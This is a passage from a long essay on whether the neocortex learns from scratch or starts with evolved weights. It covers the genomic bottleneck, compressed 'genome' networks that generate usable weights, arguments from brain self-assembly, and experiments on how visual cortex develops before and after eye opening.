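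In a debate with LeCun in October 2017, Marcus proposed ten things that AI systems might need from the start. Three concern the form of thought: structured representations like those of algebra, operations on variables, and the distinction between a type and an instance of it, such as dogs and one particular dog. Five concern the world: objects, what one can do with them, causality, continuity in space and time, and a capacity to represent sets, places, paths and lasting individuals. The other two are the ability to recognize a pattern wherever it appears and to weigh costs against benefits. LeCun replied that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus later thought his list was too short, because he had forgotten to include time.

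He took part of it from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who argues that infants begin with "core knowledge". In an email that Marcus quotes, she names at least six systems, which deal with objects and their motions, agents and their intentions, social beings and their engagement with one another, approximate number, the geometry of getting around, and the geometry of recognizing objects. She doubts that there are many more, because the more systems an infant had, the more information it would need to work out which one to use. She also finds it hard to see how anyone could arrive at ideas such as object, set and place by association alone. But she and Susan Carey think the core systems may be quite thin, with experience and culture adding a great deal.

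Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker favour a larger number of specialized faculties, or evolved modules. Pinker's list includes intuitive physics, biology and psychology, a fear of danger, a sense of contamination, mental maps of large territories, a record of other people, a sense of justice, and feelings about kin and mates. Marcus says that each seems to be universal among humans, that most appear early in life, and that most depend on brain regions found in much the same place in everyone.

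These are reasons to take the proposals seriously, but a cortex that learns from experience could produce the same pattern. All babies live among solid objects and other people, so they might all learn similar things early. If inherited long-distance wiring brings the same signals to the same cortical area in every baby, they might also learn those things in the same place.

Newborns provide better evidence. Marcus cites experiments in which they could tell speech from closely matched artificial sounds, although the differences between the two are unlikely to reach the womb. He also cites newborn chicks that seem to recognize faces and to distinguish the movement of living things from other movement. Chicks have no neocortex, however, so a brain can do this without one. Marcus is certain that humans inherit a good deal of mental machinery, but says nobody knows exactly what it is or how much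 of it serves only one purpose, such as language.

### How much survives for the cortex alone

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes objects that Zador treats the whole brain as a single unit and never considers that learning might be wildly different in the cortex and the brainstem. He expects people who believe in evolved modules to disagree with him about the cortex, and he thinks evolutionary psychology is a worthwhile subject but its framework is mistaken.

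His objection works well against most of Zador's examples. Spiders have no cortex, and mice flee from looming shapes using a brainstem circuit. Hoekstra and Robinson describe a gene that makes two *Peromyscus* species build nests for their young differently, and researchers identified it partly from gene activity in the hypothalamus. *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation* lists as an open question how the genes involved in burrowing affect brain circuits.

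The argument from selection also becomes much weaker. If the brainstem can keep a newborn alive, a cortex that is useless at first does the animal little harm. Selection could still favour starting weights that helped the cortex become useful sooner, but this doesn't require the cortex to do anything at birth.

Zador does give some examples from the cortex, which Byrnes defines broadly enough to include the hippocampus. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. These cells form a map the first time a young rat explores open ground outside its nest, so Zador infers that the tendency to make maps is innate, while each map's content is learned. He suggests that cortical areas for faces and language work similarly. Byrnes could accept the place-cell example without much trouble, since he also thinks the hippocampus inherits its design but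 not its contents.

Zador and Byrnes are closer on the neocortex than their general statements suggest. Zador mentions the old idea that the neocortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit, and notes that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring. He thinks a small genome may favour generic wiring rules of this kind because they are likely to work in many settings. This is close to Byrnes's cortical uniformity. Marcus cites evidence that the basic structure of the newborn brain forms even when synapses transmit no signals. This evidence doesn't count against Byrnes, who also accepts that genes lay out the large-scale plan. The remaining dispute is over whether the genome also sets finer connections in a way that makes them useful before the cortex learns.

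### What fits in a genome

The simplest way for a genome to specify a brain would be to list every connection. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* has room for such a list. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection needs 302 × 302 = 91,204 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

Zador shows that humans could not. He takes a brain of 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ synapses. Picking out one target neuron from 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so the full list needs

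10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four letters and so carries at most 2 bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte. The list of the brain's connections is about 600,000 times too long to fit. Zador's *Critique of Pure Learning* gives the gap as at least six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, which is slightly too high. In his lecture slides, Zador rounds the two totals to 10¹⁵ and 10⁹ bits, which do differ by a factor of a million.

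Even at a single bit per synapse, specifying the brain's connections would take about 17,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. For the cortex alone, Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that a list of connections would fill about 260 terabytes, roughly 350,000 times the genome's capacity.

So the genome can't specify each synapse in the human cortex separately. Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. Zador infers that the genome contains rules for wiring. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that species with a tighter genomic bottleneck should learn more after birth, to make up for what they could not inherit. Byrnes takes the genome's small size as a sign of random wiring in the cerebellum. We can't tell from the genome's size alone which conclusion is right, because a genome too small to list every connection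 can still specify a pattern, or leave the details to learning or to chance.

### A short rule for an edge detector

It would be a mistake to infer from the shortfall that the weights must start out random. Suppose an animal would benefit from a neuron that responds to edges at one angle before it has seen anything. The neuron receives signals from a patch of 20 by 20 points, so it has 400 weights. At 8 bits per weight, a list of them takes

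400 × 8 = 3,200 bits

But the weights of a good edge detector follow a regular pattern of stripes that fade toward the sides. A formula can produce them:

w(x, y) = exp(−[(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²] / 2σ²) × cos(2πu/λ + φ)

where u = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ. The formula has six adjustable parameters. Two of them, x₀ and y₀, give the centre of the pattern, σ sets its size, θ its angle and λ the spacing of the stripes, and φ shifts the stripes sideways. At 8 bits each, they take

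6 × 8 = 48 bits

The formula's 48 bits are about one sixty-seventh of the length of the list. Doubling the width and height of the patch would quadruple the list, but the formula would still need only 48 bits. If the angle changes by a fixed amount from each neuron to the next, one more number is enough to specify a whole row of detectors with different preferred angles. The genome would also need room for instructions that do the job of the formula, but only once, however many detectors there were.

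A short formula can describe weights only if they follow a pattern. With 48 bits, a formula can distinguish 2⁴⁸ filters, or about 280 trillion, a tiny fraction of the 2³²⁰⁰ that a full list could describe. Almost any set of 400 weights chosen at random would therefore have no short formula. A genome could give a visual area a preference for edges, but it could not store the appearance of a thousand acquaintances or the vocabulary of a language. The amount of genetic information needed to pass on a piece of knowledge depends on how regular that knowledge is, so even a circuit with a great many synapses may need little.

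### Growing a large network from a small one

An edge detector is an easy case because people already know the formula. Shuvaev and colleagues asked whether a short set of rules could also produce a network that does a whole task. They used a small "genome" network (the g-network) to generate the weights of a much larger "phenotype" network (the p-network), which does the task.

Every neuron in the p-network has a label made of ones and zeros, which stand for the presence or absence of certain molecules on its surface. An input neuron's label gives its row and column in the image. The g-network receives the labels of two neurons and calculates the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the complete p-network.

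To find a good g-network, Shuvaev and colleagues alternated between training the p-network and training the g-network. They started the p-network with random weights and trained it briefly on its task. Then they trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels, which it could do only roughly because it was too small to memorize them. They used these rough weights as the p-network's new starting point and repeated the cycle. After 500 cycles in the experiment with handwritten digits, the weights performed the task well and were regular enough for the g-network to generate.

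They then measured how well the p-network performed before any further training:

| Task | Weights and other parameters in the p-network | Compression | Performance before training | Performance of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Small color photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
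| BeamRider, a video game | about 3.3 million | 492-fold | almost the trained level | – |

Guessing would give 10% in the first three rows. In BeamRider, the p-network still played well from the start after compression of about 3,500-fold. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the digit network's weights, its accuracy fell to chance, so that accuracy had depended on which connection had which weight. Oddly, the shuffled network still learned much faster than usual.

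Without compression, the patterns in the digit network's weights looked like templates for particular digits, but with compression they seemed to resemble Gabor filters, which are striped edge detectors of the kind the formula above produces. Nobody had trained the g-network specifically to make edge detectors. The resemblance probably arose because such patterns are useful and take little information to describe.

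On the photographs, the compressed network started well ahead of a network with random weights, but then learned no faster than the random network would have from the same level of performance. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* reports the opposite result, with evolved networks starting no better but learning faster. Inherited weights can evidently improve either a network's initial performance or its speed of learning.

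### Where the inherited weights carried over

A rule that is useful to a species should work for more than the task on which it evolved. The results were mixed. Weights from the digit task did not help the network recognize clothes and slowed learning slightly, perhaps because the network first had to unlearn the digit task.

Weights learned from the photographs helped much more with reading house numbers. A network with random weights took about 20 passes through the training images, while one that started with all the photograph weights took a single pass. The compressed weights did just as well as the full set, with 92 times fewer numbers. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes, against 4.8 for a direct copy. But transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random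 weights. Apparently the early layers detected features common to many images, and the late ones were tied to particular categories. If the cortex is similar, we would expect inherited weights to be most useful near the senses.

In another experiment, networks controlled a simulated two-legged "cheetah" that had to run as fast as possible. Uncompressed networks often made it move in strange ways, such as tumbling on its head or sliding on its back, while networks compressed through a bottleneck made it run normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by 50%, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed networks recovered much sooner. This supports Zador's suggestion that a small genome may be an advantage because it has no room for solutions that depend on accidental details. But the networks were compressed only 4.9-fold, so the experiment is weak evidence about bottlenecks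 as narrow as the human genome.

The experiments show that a short rule can produce weights good enough to recognize images, a task people usually assign to the cortex, but not that evolution has found such rules for any real cortex. Even the strongest compression was about a hundred times weaker than the cortex would need. The training also differed from evolution because each generation's learned weights directly altered the next generation's genome, which Shuvaev and colleagues say is biologically unrealistic. They argue that ordinary selection could reach a similar result more slowly, since it favours individuals that learn a useful ability quickly, and it may eventually make that ability innate.

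### Bottlenecks with copied parts and with chance

A follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026), describes a network made of identical modules in a chain, which is closer to the idea of a cortex made of repeated circuits. The network reads a stream of ones and zeros and has to answer questions that require memory, such as whether the number of ones among the last N digits is odd or even. Each time it masters one value of N, it gets another copy of the module for the next value.

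Only the links between modules differ, and a g-network generates them from the index numbers of the two neurons and the module. For sequences of up to 40 digits and modules of 80 neurons, ordinary training would have to set the weights of 38 × 80 × 80 = 243,200 such links. With the g-network, the number of trained parameters hardly grows as the sequences get longer. The generated links were very similar from one module to the next, while directly trained links were unrelated.

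Networks with small modules also withstood random changes to their weights better if a g-network had generated them. That comparison is less clear than it looks, because the noise had the same absolute size in both kinds of network although their weights differed in scale. The study also did not test ability at birth, since the output connections still had to be learned. It mainly shows how little extra information a genome would need to wire up more copies of a circuit it already encodes.

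Other researchers have applied the bottleneck in different ways. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) compresses the rules by which connections learn, which would fit Byrnes's view of the cortex. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome sets a range of likely values for each weight, and the actual value is drawn at random from that range.

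Byrnes's argument about random mixing makes chance relevant here. A g-network works only if a neuron with a given label has the same role in every individual, which is not true of the mixing cells in the fruit fly's mushroom body. In an orderly area such as V1, one label for a small group of neighbouring cells might be enough.

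## The case that starting weights and learning cannot be separated

Byrnes and Zador both write as if a brain had a describable starting state. An artificial network has one because a programmer sets its weights before training begins. Some researchers doubt that a brain ever has a comparable moment before learning begins. If they are right, nobody can say whether the cortex starts with random or evolved weights without first defining "starts".

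### Looking for the starting point

Jan, the commenter who disputed random mixing under *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, also raised this objection. He asked Byrnes whether a brain counts as initialized when the first synapses form, when it has pruned its surplus synapses, at birth, when all the senses begin to send signals, or, jokingly, after college. Jan thinks that a brain sets up its connections and refines them at the same time, so whether to call a change setup or refinement is a matter of taste.

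The answer depends on the date chosen. When the first synapses form, the cortex has hardly any connections, so it has almost no starting weights of either kind. At birth it has many more, but the brain's own activity may already have changed some of them. Birth also comes at different stages of development in different species.

Byrnes replied with a test that doesn't depend on a date. If people someday write code that does the same useful computations as the neocortex, for the same reasons, could that code learn from scratch?

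Jan found this conceivable, though he expected the program to get there by a different route than a brain does. He didn't think what evolution had put into the cortex was strictly necessary. The program would lack some quirks that evolution left in the cortex, but he thought these probably didn't matter much.

Byrnes felt that Jan had misunderstood him as claiming that any learner would eventually catch up with the brain. He argued that the neocortex must have evolved to carry out particular computations, because it learns language and random lumps of matter don't. A good explanation of those computations would also specify a program that needs no more data than the neocortex does and makes the same kinds of mistakes in the same situations.

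### Evolved weights by way of the learning rule

Jan accepted that all the inherited information could be in the architecture and the learning rule, with none in the starting weights. But the learning rule could move that information into the weights very quickly. In his extreme example, the first step of learning sets every weight to its value in an adult brain. He saw no benefit in assuming random starting weights if they might last for only one step.

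A milder version of his example adds one term to an ordinary learning rule:

new weight = old weight + β × (inherited target − old weight) + ordinary learning step

If β is 1, the weight jumps to its target in one step, as in Jan's example. If β is 0.5 and we ignore ordinary learning, each step halves the distance to the target, leaving (½)¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of the original distance after ten steps. If β then falls to zero, ordinary learning takes over. Someone who first examined the network at that point couldn't tell whether it had started near the targets or moved there. The genome would need much the same information either way, so the targets would still have to follow some short formula, like the one for edge detectors.

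Byrnes could reasonably deny that this is learning. He describes the cortex's inherited learning rules as changing connections "in a situation-dependent way", whereas a pull toward a fixed target does not depend on the situation. Spontaneous activity such as retinal waves is harder to classify. Byrnes suggests in a footnote that the waves may serve as fake sensory data for the learning algorithm.

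Jan was willing to put all the evolved content in the architecture and learning rule in an abstract theory of the mind. He was not convinced that real brains work that way, and he cited research on neurons descended from the same parent cell that may show their starting connections are not random. He expected a specification for the cortex to contain a great deal of evolved content, whether in the starting weights or elsewhere.

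An engineer should care more about that last point than about the label, because a program can pass Byrnes's test and still have a learning rule that takes decades to work out.

### Circuits that change as they form

Learning in an artificial network usually changes only the strengths of connections, but Jan pointed out that learning in a brain also adds and removes connections. *the brain that builds itself*, a later post apparently by the same Jan, gives examples. In the zebrafish tectum, a growing branch of a neuron tends to anchor itself where it has made a synapse. In a chick's retina, a branch shrinks when researchers block its activity and grows again when they allow it. When researchers train a tadpole with a visual stimulus, neurons in its tectum put out new growths that respond to that stimulus. AI engineers keep the model separate from the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts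 it, but in these animals the activity a circuit produces also rebuilds the circuit.

The post also describes a simulation of a growing neuron. At first, its branches connect to any partner they reach. Then the synapses that fire out of step with their neighbours disappear, and the neuron stops growing when it loses branches as fast as it adds them. The remaining synapses fire together, although nobody specified which ones should survive.

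These examples come from the tectum and the retina, so they show what growing neurons can do but not how much of the cortex forms this way. Byrnes also puts the tectum among the parts of the brain that don't learn from scratch. Activity can evidently shape a growing circuit whether or not it belongs to a part that learns from scratch.

The post's conclusion is closer to Byrnes's view than Jan's comments are. It suggests, only as a guess, that human cognition may need little specification, because any learner with similar input and computing capacity might arrive at roughly the same structure. If so, an engineer could ignore how brains grow and concentrate on the learner and its data.

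Another commenter told Byrnes that brains do not cleanly separate the learning algorithm from memory. In his view, the cortex generates patterns of activity from the beginning, which are nonsense at first but partly resemble patterns in the natural world, so learning only has to match them to experience. Byrnes largely agreed. He replied that architecture could bias activity in this way, and mentioned the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the idea that a large random network contains some smaller networks that happen to be good starting points. Organized activity before experience therefore does not prove that evolution set the weights.

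### What growth adds to the genome

In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger asks what information it takes to make an intelligent neural network. He explains his answer in a 2022 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*). Artificial networks have a design period, then an "on switch", then a learning period. Brains also have a time before learning, when neurons can't yet fire or haven't yet connected, but no switch marks its end. Once neurons connect, they start to excite one another, and Hiesinger calls the resulting waves of activity the brain "learning from itself". Later, growth still depends on input from the senses, and learning still switches genes on and off.

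Hiesinger argues that growth unfolds information that nobody could have read off the genome beforehand. We only know that an apple seed becomes an apple tree because we have seen it happen. Genes also don't correspond neatly to connections between neurons. He imagines a mutation that makes a common metabolic enzyme 5% more active. The mutation makes no difference to the heart or kidneys, but it speeds up one neuron just as that neuron is forming its connections, which changes the brain's wiring.

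He supports the argument with rule 110, a procedure for changing a row of white and black cells. A white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black. A black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Every other cell stays as it is. If 1 stands for black and 0 for white, a single black cell grows to the left like this:

1 → 11 → 111 → 1101 → 11111 → 110001

With a suitable starting row, rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, so no general method can answer every question about what it will eventually do. Hiesinger concludes that the only way to find the thousandth row is to grow it, and suspects the same is true of brains.

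The argument from rule 110 is weaker than it looks. The mathematical result covers an unlimited future and every possible starting row. Some rows are easy to predict (an all-white row stays white), and a laptop can compute a thousand rows almost instantly. Evolution has also selected genomes that produce reliable results. Hiesinger himself says that rule 110 is too simple to be a good model of brain development. When the interviewer suggested that nobody could infer the growth algorithm from DNA even in principle, he said he didn't know.

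*Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity"* (2016) draws a much more hopeful conclusion from the small size of the genome. It cites work by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showing that an object can't be more complex than the program and data that produce it, so the brain should be far simpler than a full map of its connections suggests. Chaitin measures complexity by the length of the shortest complete description. The thousandth row of rule 110 has about a thousand digits, but "start with one black cell and apply rule 110 until row 1,000" describes it completely. Growing the row takes time but adds nothing to that description. Chance and experience do add to the description of a real brain, so Chaitin's limit doesn't mean that an adult's memories would fit in a genome.

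Hiesinger concludes that engineers have no shortcut to human-like intelligence. They would have to grow networks from artificial genomes, test them, and let the better genomes survive. He and his colleagues have tried a simple version with a few dozen genes and a few hundred rounds of simulated development. He says that even this takes orders of magnitude more computing than ordinary training, and so far it has never produced better results. In January 2022, he said he saw no reason to grow a network for a single task such as recognizing faces, but thought that more general intelligence might require it. Companies have since trained language models to do a very wide range of tasks without growing them, which counts against his suggestion.

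Hiesinger claims more firmly that a copy of human intelligence would need every molecular detail. But development tolerates more disturbance than that seems to imply. He reports that one can kill half the cells in part of a fly's developing visual system, and the remaining cells fill the space so well that the result looks normal. He also allows that a machine could be more intelligent than people in many ways without having human intelligence, so AGI needn't work as a human brain does.

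AI designers may also be able to use the genome's compression without imitating growth. *Constructive connectomics* (2022) proposes that as cells divide, their lineages leave gradients of gene activity across the brain, which growing fibres can follow. The paper adds that other compressed codes, such as Shuvaev and colleagues' g-network, can generate connections without the constraints of building a brain.

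### A compressed model instead of a blueprint

*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) describes the genome as a compressed "generative model" of the organism. Zador writes that the genome encodes "blueprints" for wiring, but Mitchell and Cheney reject that metaphor because each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the finished building. They also dislike "program" because it suggests explicit instructions that cells carry out in order.

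They compare the genome to the narrow middle layer of a variational autoencoder, a kind of neural network that learns to produce new examples of something, such as pictures of horses. An encoder compresses each picture into a small set of numbers in the middle layer, and a decoder turns those numbers back into a picture. The middle layer has no room for every pixel, so it has to capture what horses have in common. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder and development is the decoder.

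The comparison is loose, as Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge. An embryo has to build its decoder as it grows, because each new type of cell reads the genome differently. Evolution also has no picture to compare its results with and works only through which organisms reproduce. But the analogy explains why so many genes affect each trait, and why an organism can tolerate so many small mutations.

Mitchell and Cheney note that each new AI model starts with random weights and has to do its own compression, whereas every animal inherits a model that evolution has already compressed. The inherited model they have in mind is the genome, not a set of synapses. Such a genome could produce a cortex with useful starting weights or one whose fine connections are random, so their point is not necessarily an objection to Byrnes.

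Mitchell and Cheney also warn engineers against copying the genome alone. Proteins fold and tissues bend according to physics that no gene has to specify, and the genome only steers these processes. Growing artificial organisms in a computer would therefore require simulating physics too. However, Mitchell and Cheney also point to research that uses machine learning to find both the artificial genome and the process that decodes it. An engineer who only wants good starting weights may be able to train a decoder instead of simulating embryonic development.

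### Four questions for experiments

We can find out what a given part of the brain contains at a given age without agreeing on when a brain starts. Four narrower questions cover most of what an engineer needs to know.

Jan told Byrnes that neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at particular angles, even in animals that have never seen anything. If that is right, the visual cortex is not a random network when vision begins. People who believe in evolved starting weights would lose one of their best examples if this selectivity appeared only after the eyes opened.

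Byrnes asked whether Jan's claim holds without retinal waves, and Jan cited mice that have abnormal waves and impaired vision. The answer would help engineers decide whether to copy a learning rule or look for more specific wiring instructions.

If cortical areas run much the same algorithm, the auditory cortex should learn to process images when it receives signals from the eyes. Starting weights specialized for sound might hinder that learning. But even if the auditory cortex learned to do this, that wouldn't prove its starting weights were random, because Shuvaev and colleagues found that weights learned on one task can sometimes help with another.

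An inherited detector for a high-level category, such as faces or places, would probably require much more genetic information than an inherited edge detector. Byrnes argues that the genome can't make people want "lots of biological descendants" directly, because each brain learns that concept for itself and the genome can't specify which neurons will represent it. If the cortex turns out to have inherited detectors for some high-level categories, the genome could connect motives to them, and engineers might be able to build motives into an AI system in the same way.

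## What the visual cortex can do before the eyes open

Of these four questions, the one about V1 at the start of vision is the easiest to test, because researchers can measure what a V1 neuron prefers. They show the animal a grating, a set of parallel stripes, and rotate it through different angles while recording how strongly the neuron fires. They can also vary the stripes' width, speed and direction of motion, and which eye sees them. Gorzek and Trachtenberg report that V1 neurons have preferences for these features in mice, rats, ferrets, cats and macaques, so the common ancestor of these animals probably had neurons with such preferences too.

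Ferrets and cats, like mice, are born with their eyes shut, and ferrets don't open them for 30 to 35 days. Researchers can therefore record from V1 when the animal has seen almost nothing, or delay vision further by raising it in the dark or stitching its eyelids shut. However, closed lids let some light through, and Griswold and Van Hooser (2025) note in *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex* that the V1 of a 25-day-old ferret already responds to this light.

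### Kittens with no visual experience

In 1963 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from V1 in very young kittens that had no visual experience. In other kittens they closed one eye, at various ages and for various lengths of time. Hubel and Wiesel concluded, as Gorzek and Trachtenberg recount, that V1 was mostly adult-like from birth. On this view, vision only maintains what is already there, and V1 doesn't need visual experience until about a week after the eyes open. Espinosa and Stryker (2012), in *Development and Plasticity of the Primary Visual Cortex*, still credit Hubel and Wiesel with revealing an early innate period, followed by a critical period in which experience can change V1 dramatically.

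Later experiments have supported Hubel and Wiesel on some features of V1 but not others, and the results also depend on the species, the layer of cortex and the eye. If they had been right about every feature, V1 would be a poor example of a cortex that learns from scratch.

### Maps and preferred angles

V1's map of the visual field forms before the eyes open, and orientation selectivity also appears early. In mice, Ko, Mrsic-Flogel and Hofer (2014), in *Emergence of Feature-Specific Connectivity in Cortical Microcircuits in the Absence of Visual Experience*, compared 13 animals at eye opening with 18 that had seen normally for about ten days and six that had spent those days in complete darkness. They measured selectivity as follows:

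index = (response to preferred angle − response to perpendicular angle) ÷ (sum of the two responses)

The index averaged 0.61 at eye opening, 0.66 after normal vision and 0.68 after darkness. A neuron with an index of 0.61 responds about four times as strongly to its preferred angle as to the perpendicular one, and at 0.68 the ratio is about five. The share of neurons that responded reliably and selectively rose from 32% at eye opening to 55% with vision and 50% without it, but the difference between 55% and 50% could easily be due to chance. In mice, this selectivity is already fairly mature at eye opening and continues to mature in the dark.

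Cats and ferrets have an orderly map of preferred angles in V1, which mice lack. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* describes how the preferred angle changes smoothly from one cell to the next across the surface, forming patterns like pinwheels. According to *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain*, ferrets have an early version of this map before their eyes open, and kittens develop a normal one even if both eyes are deprived of vision for the first three weeks. Longer deprivation degrades it. V1 also devotes more of its circuitry to horizontal and vertical edges than to slanted ones. Ferrets and monkeys don't have to see a world of horizons and tree trunks to develop this bias, though it would suit one.

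All this supports Jan's claim that V1 neurons prefer particular angles in animals that have never seen anything, but it doesn't show that evolution set their weights one by one. *Emergent Orientation Selectivity from Random Networks in Mouse Visual Cortex* (Pattadkal, Mato and colleagues, 2018) describes a model of mouse V1 whose neurons had preferred angles even though their connections were random. The model also predicted that a neuron's preferred angle would shift with the width of the stripes, and recordings from mice showed such shifts.

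Gorzek and Trachtenberg describe a similar explanation for layer 4. Some retinal cells respond to a bright spot and others to a dark one. If a cortical neuron happens to receive signals from a few bright-spot cells on one side and a few dark-spot cells on the other, it will respond best to an edge that runs between them. The angle of that edge is a matter of chance. In support of this explanation, orientation selectivity failed to develop in young ferrets when researchers suppressed the bright-spot cells. Layer 4 neurons are also just as selective when the rest of the cortex is silent and only the thalamus drives them. A preference for edges can therefore come from an orderly retina and haphazard wiring, so the preference is weaker evidence for evolved cortical weights than it first appears.

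### Why blurred vision can be worse than none

White, Coppola and Fitzpatrick found in 2001 that a little vision was worse for the development of orientation selectivity in ferrets than none. In ferrets raised in complete darkness, selectivity improved after the normal time of eye opening, though it stopped short of the adult level. In ferrets whose lids were stitched shut, which left them a little vision, it failed to mature at all. If vision merely maintained V1, we would expect the ferrets with a little vision to have done better.

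A stitched eyelid lets light through but blurs the edges. One natural explanation is that V1 learns from the blurred input, whereas in the dark it can learn only from spontaneous activity. That would fit Byrnes's view that the cortex runs a learning algorithm on whatever input it gets. Blurred light might instead disrupt the spontaneous activity that would have improved the circuit. Either way, dark-rearing and lid-stitching experiments test different things, so their results can't simply be combined.

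The layers of V1 also differ in how much they depend on vision. A study of ferrets with stitched eyelids found that selectivity in layer 4 developed without good vision, while selectivity in layers 2 and 3 depended on how well the animal could see. In kittens with both eyes stitched shut, V1's responses grew stronger for about a week after the eyes would normally have opened, then fell back to their starting level. This rise and fall fits well with Hubel and Wiesel's idea of maintenance.

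### Direction of motion

A neuron that prefers vertical stripes may respond equally whether they drift left or right. In ferrets, most V1 neurons start out much like this. In *The development of cortical circuits for motion discrimination*, Smith, Sederberg and colleagues (2015) found that at eye opening these neurons were strongly selective for angle but only weakly selective for direction. Over the following weeks, selectivity for direction rose greatly and V1's responses became sparser. *Synaptic and intrinsic mechanisms underlying development of cortical direction selectivity* attributes the improvement partly to changes in the signals a neuron receives and partly to a drop in the voltage at which it fires. Mice and kittens, unlike ferrets, have some preference for direction from the start.

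Ferrets need vision to develop direction selectivity, but they may not learn it from what they see. *An early phase of instructive plasticity before the typical onset of sensory experience* reports an experiment that tested this. Young ferrets watched gratings whose stripes jumped about irregularly instead of drifting. In ferrets with no visual experience, a few hours of this made V1 neurons selective for the irregular motion. Ferrets that had already seen for one to ten days did not become selective for it, and developed ordinary direction selectivity while watching the same stimulus.

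In the older ferrets, vision seems to have triggered a change whose result was already settled, while the younger ones learned something evolution could not have prepared them for. Around the normal time of eye opening, V1 apparently switches from being able to learn almost any pattern of motion to completing a predetermined one. An experimenter who only compared ferrets with and without vision would conclude that both the older and the younger ferrets had learned to detect direction.

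Griswold and Van Hooser tested what happens when ordinary vision starts during the earlier, more open period. They used forceps to open one or both eyes of ferrets on day 25, when retinal waves were still active. For two hours a day over four days, they handled the ferrets gently to keep them awake and let them look around the laboratory. They handled control ferrets the same way, but with their eyes still closed. They then left both groups undisturbed until day 55 to 68, when they recorded from V1.

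Preferences for angle and stripe width looked nearly normal, and orientation selectivity was slightly higher than in controls, but the response to speed had changed. When one eye had opened early, neurons driven by that eye responded to the slowest stimulus at 35% of their maximum on average, compared with 20% in controls. When both eyes had opened early, the figure was 33%, but this difference from controls could be due to chance. Neurons also fired much more than in controls when there was nothing to see. This happened on both sides of the brain, even in neurons driven by an eye that had opened on time.

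Eight hours of early vision altered V1 for at least a month. Griswold and Van Hooser speculate that closed eyelids protect the cortex until its circuits are ready for real images. They also suggest that early vision may contribute to the problems with motion perception that some very premature babies have later in life. If they are right, the genome provides a schedule for learning as well as a learning rule, and an engineer who copied only the rule might get worse results by introducing good data too soon.

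### The second eye

Each side of V1 receives signals from both eyes, but mostly from the contralateral eye, the one on the opposite side of the head. The eye on the same side is called the ipsilateral eye. When the eyes first open, the contralateral eye drives nearly all the activity in V1. Gorzek and Trachtenberg argue that the pathways from the two eyes develop by different rules, and that much of the confusion about what vision does comes from mixing them up.

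The contralateral pathway depends little on vision or on the other eye. In mice, its selectivity continues to improve in the dark, and closing the ipsilateral eye doesn't strengthen its responses. The ipsilateral pathway needs vision and also competes with the other eye. When researchers stitched a mouse's contralateral eye shut, too few neurons came to respond to the ipsilateral eye, and those that did were poorly tuned, even though that eye could see normally. When researchers instead silenced the contralateral retina, responses to the ipsilateral eye developed faster than normal. Apparently, a mismatched signal from the stronger eye disrupts this development more than no signal does.

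This would explain why Hubel and Wiesel, and many researchers after them, thought vision did little in the first week. They measured ocular dominance, the relative strength of the two eyes in driving V1. If an experimenter closes the contralateral eye during that week, the closed eye's responses mature fairly normally, but the ipsilateral eye's responses fail to develop and stay weak. The balance between the eyes therefore remains as it was at eye opening, so measuring ocular dominance doesn't reveal the failure.

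Many V1 neurons eventually respond to both eyes, and the animal uses their responses to judge depth. To be useful, such a neuron should prefer edges at about the same angle through each eye, but the match needn't be perfect. *Development and matching of binocular orientation preference in mouse V1* cites differences of up to 15 degrees in cats and 20 in macaques. In mice, the match develops after the eyes open. When researchers followed the same neurons in mice for weeks, they saw neurons that had responded to one eye gain input from the other, while many of the early, poorly matched binocular neurons lost input from one eye. This is more like recruitment than the process researchers once supposed, in which each neuron gradually adjusted its two preferences until they agreed.

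Chang, Whitney and Fitzpatrick (2020), in *Experience-dependent reorganization drives development of a binocularly unified cortical representation of orientation*, found that experience reorganizes V1 in ferrets to produce a single map of preferred angles for both eyes. Many researchers had assumed that cats and ferrets, which have orderly maps, were born with this shared map.

Natural scenes give another example of a combination that needs vision. A V1 neuron responds to one small part of the scene, but what surrounds that part can strengthen or weaken the response. Pecka, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes*, found that neurons become sensitive to surroundings with the statistical structure of natural images only if the animal sees normally after its eyes open. Gorzek and Trachtenberg generalize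 from cases like these that V1 can build detectors for single features largely without vision, but needs vision to combine features in ways that suit the animal's environment. Much of their evidence comes from mice and from Trachtenberg's own laboratory, and direction selectivity in ferrets, a single feature, doesn't fit the pattern well.

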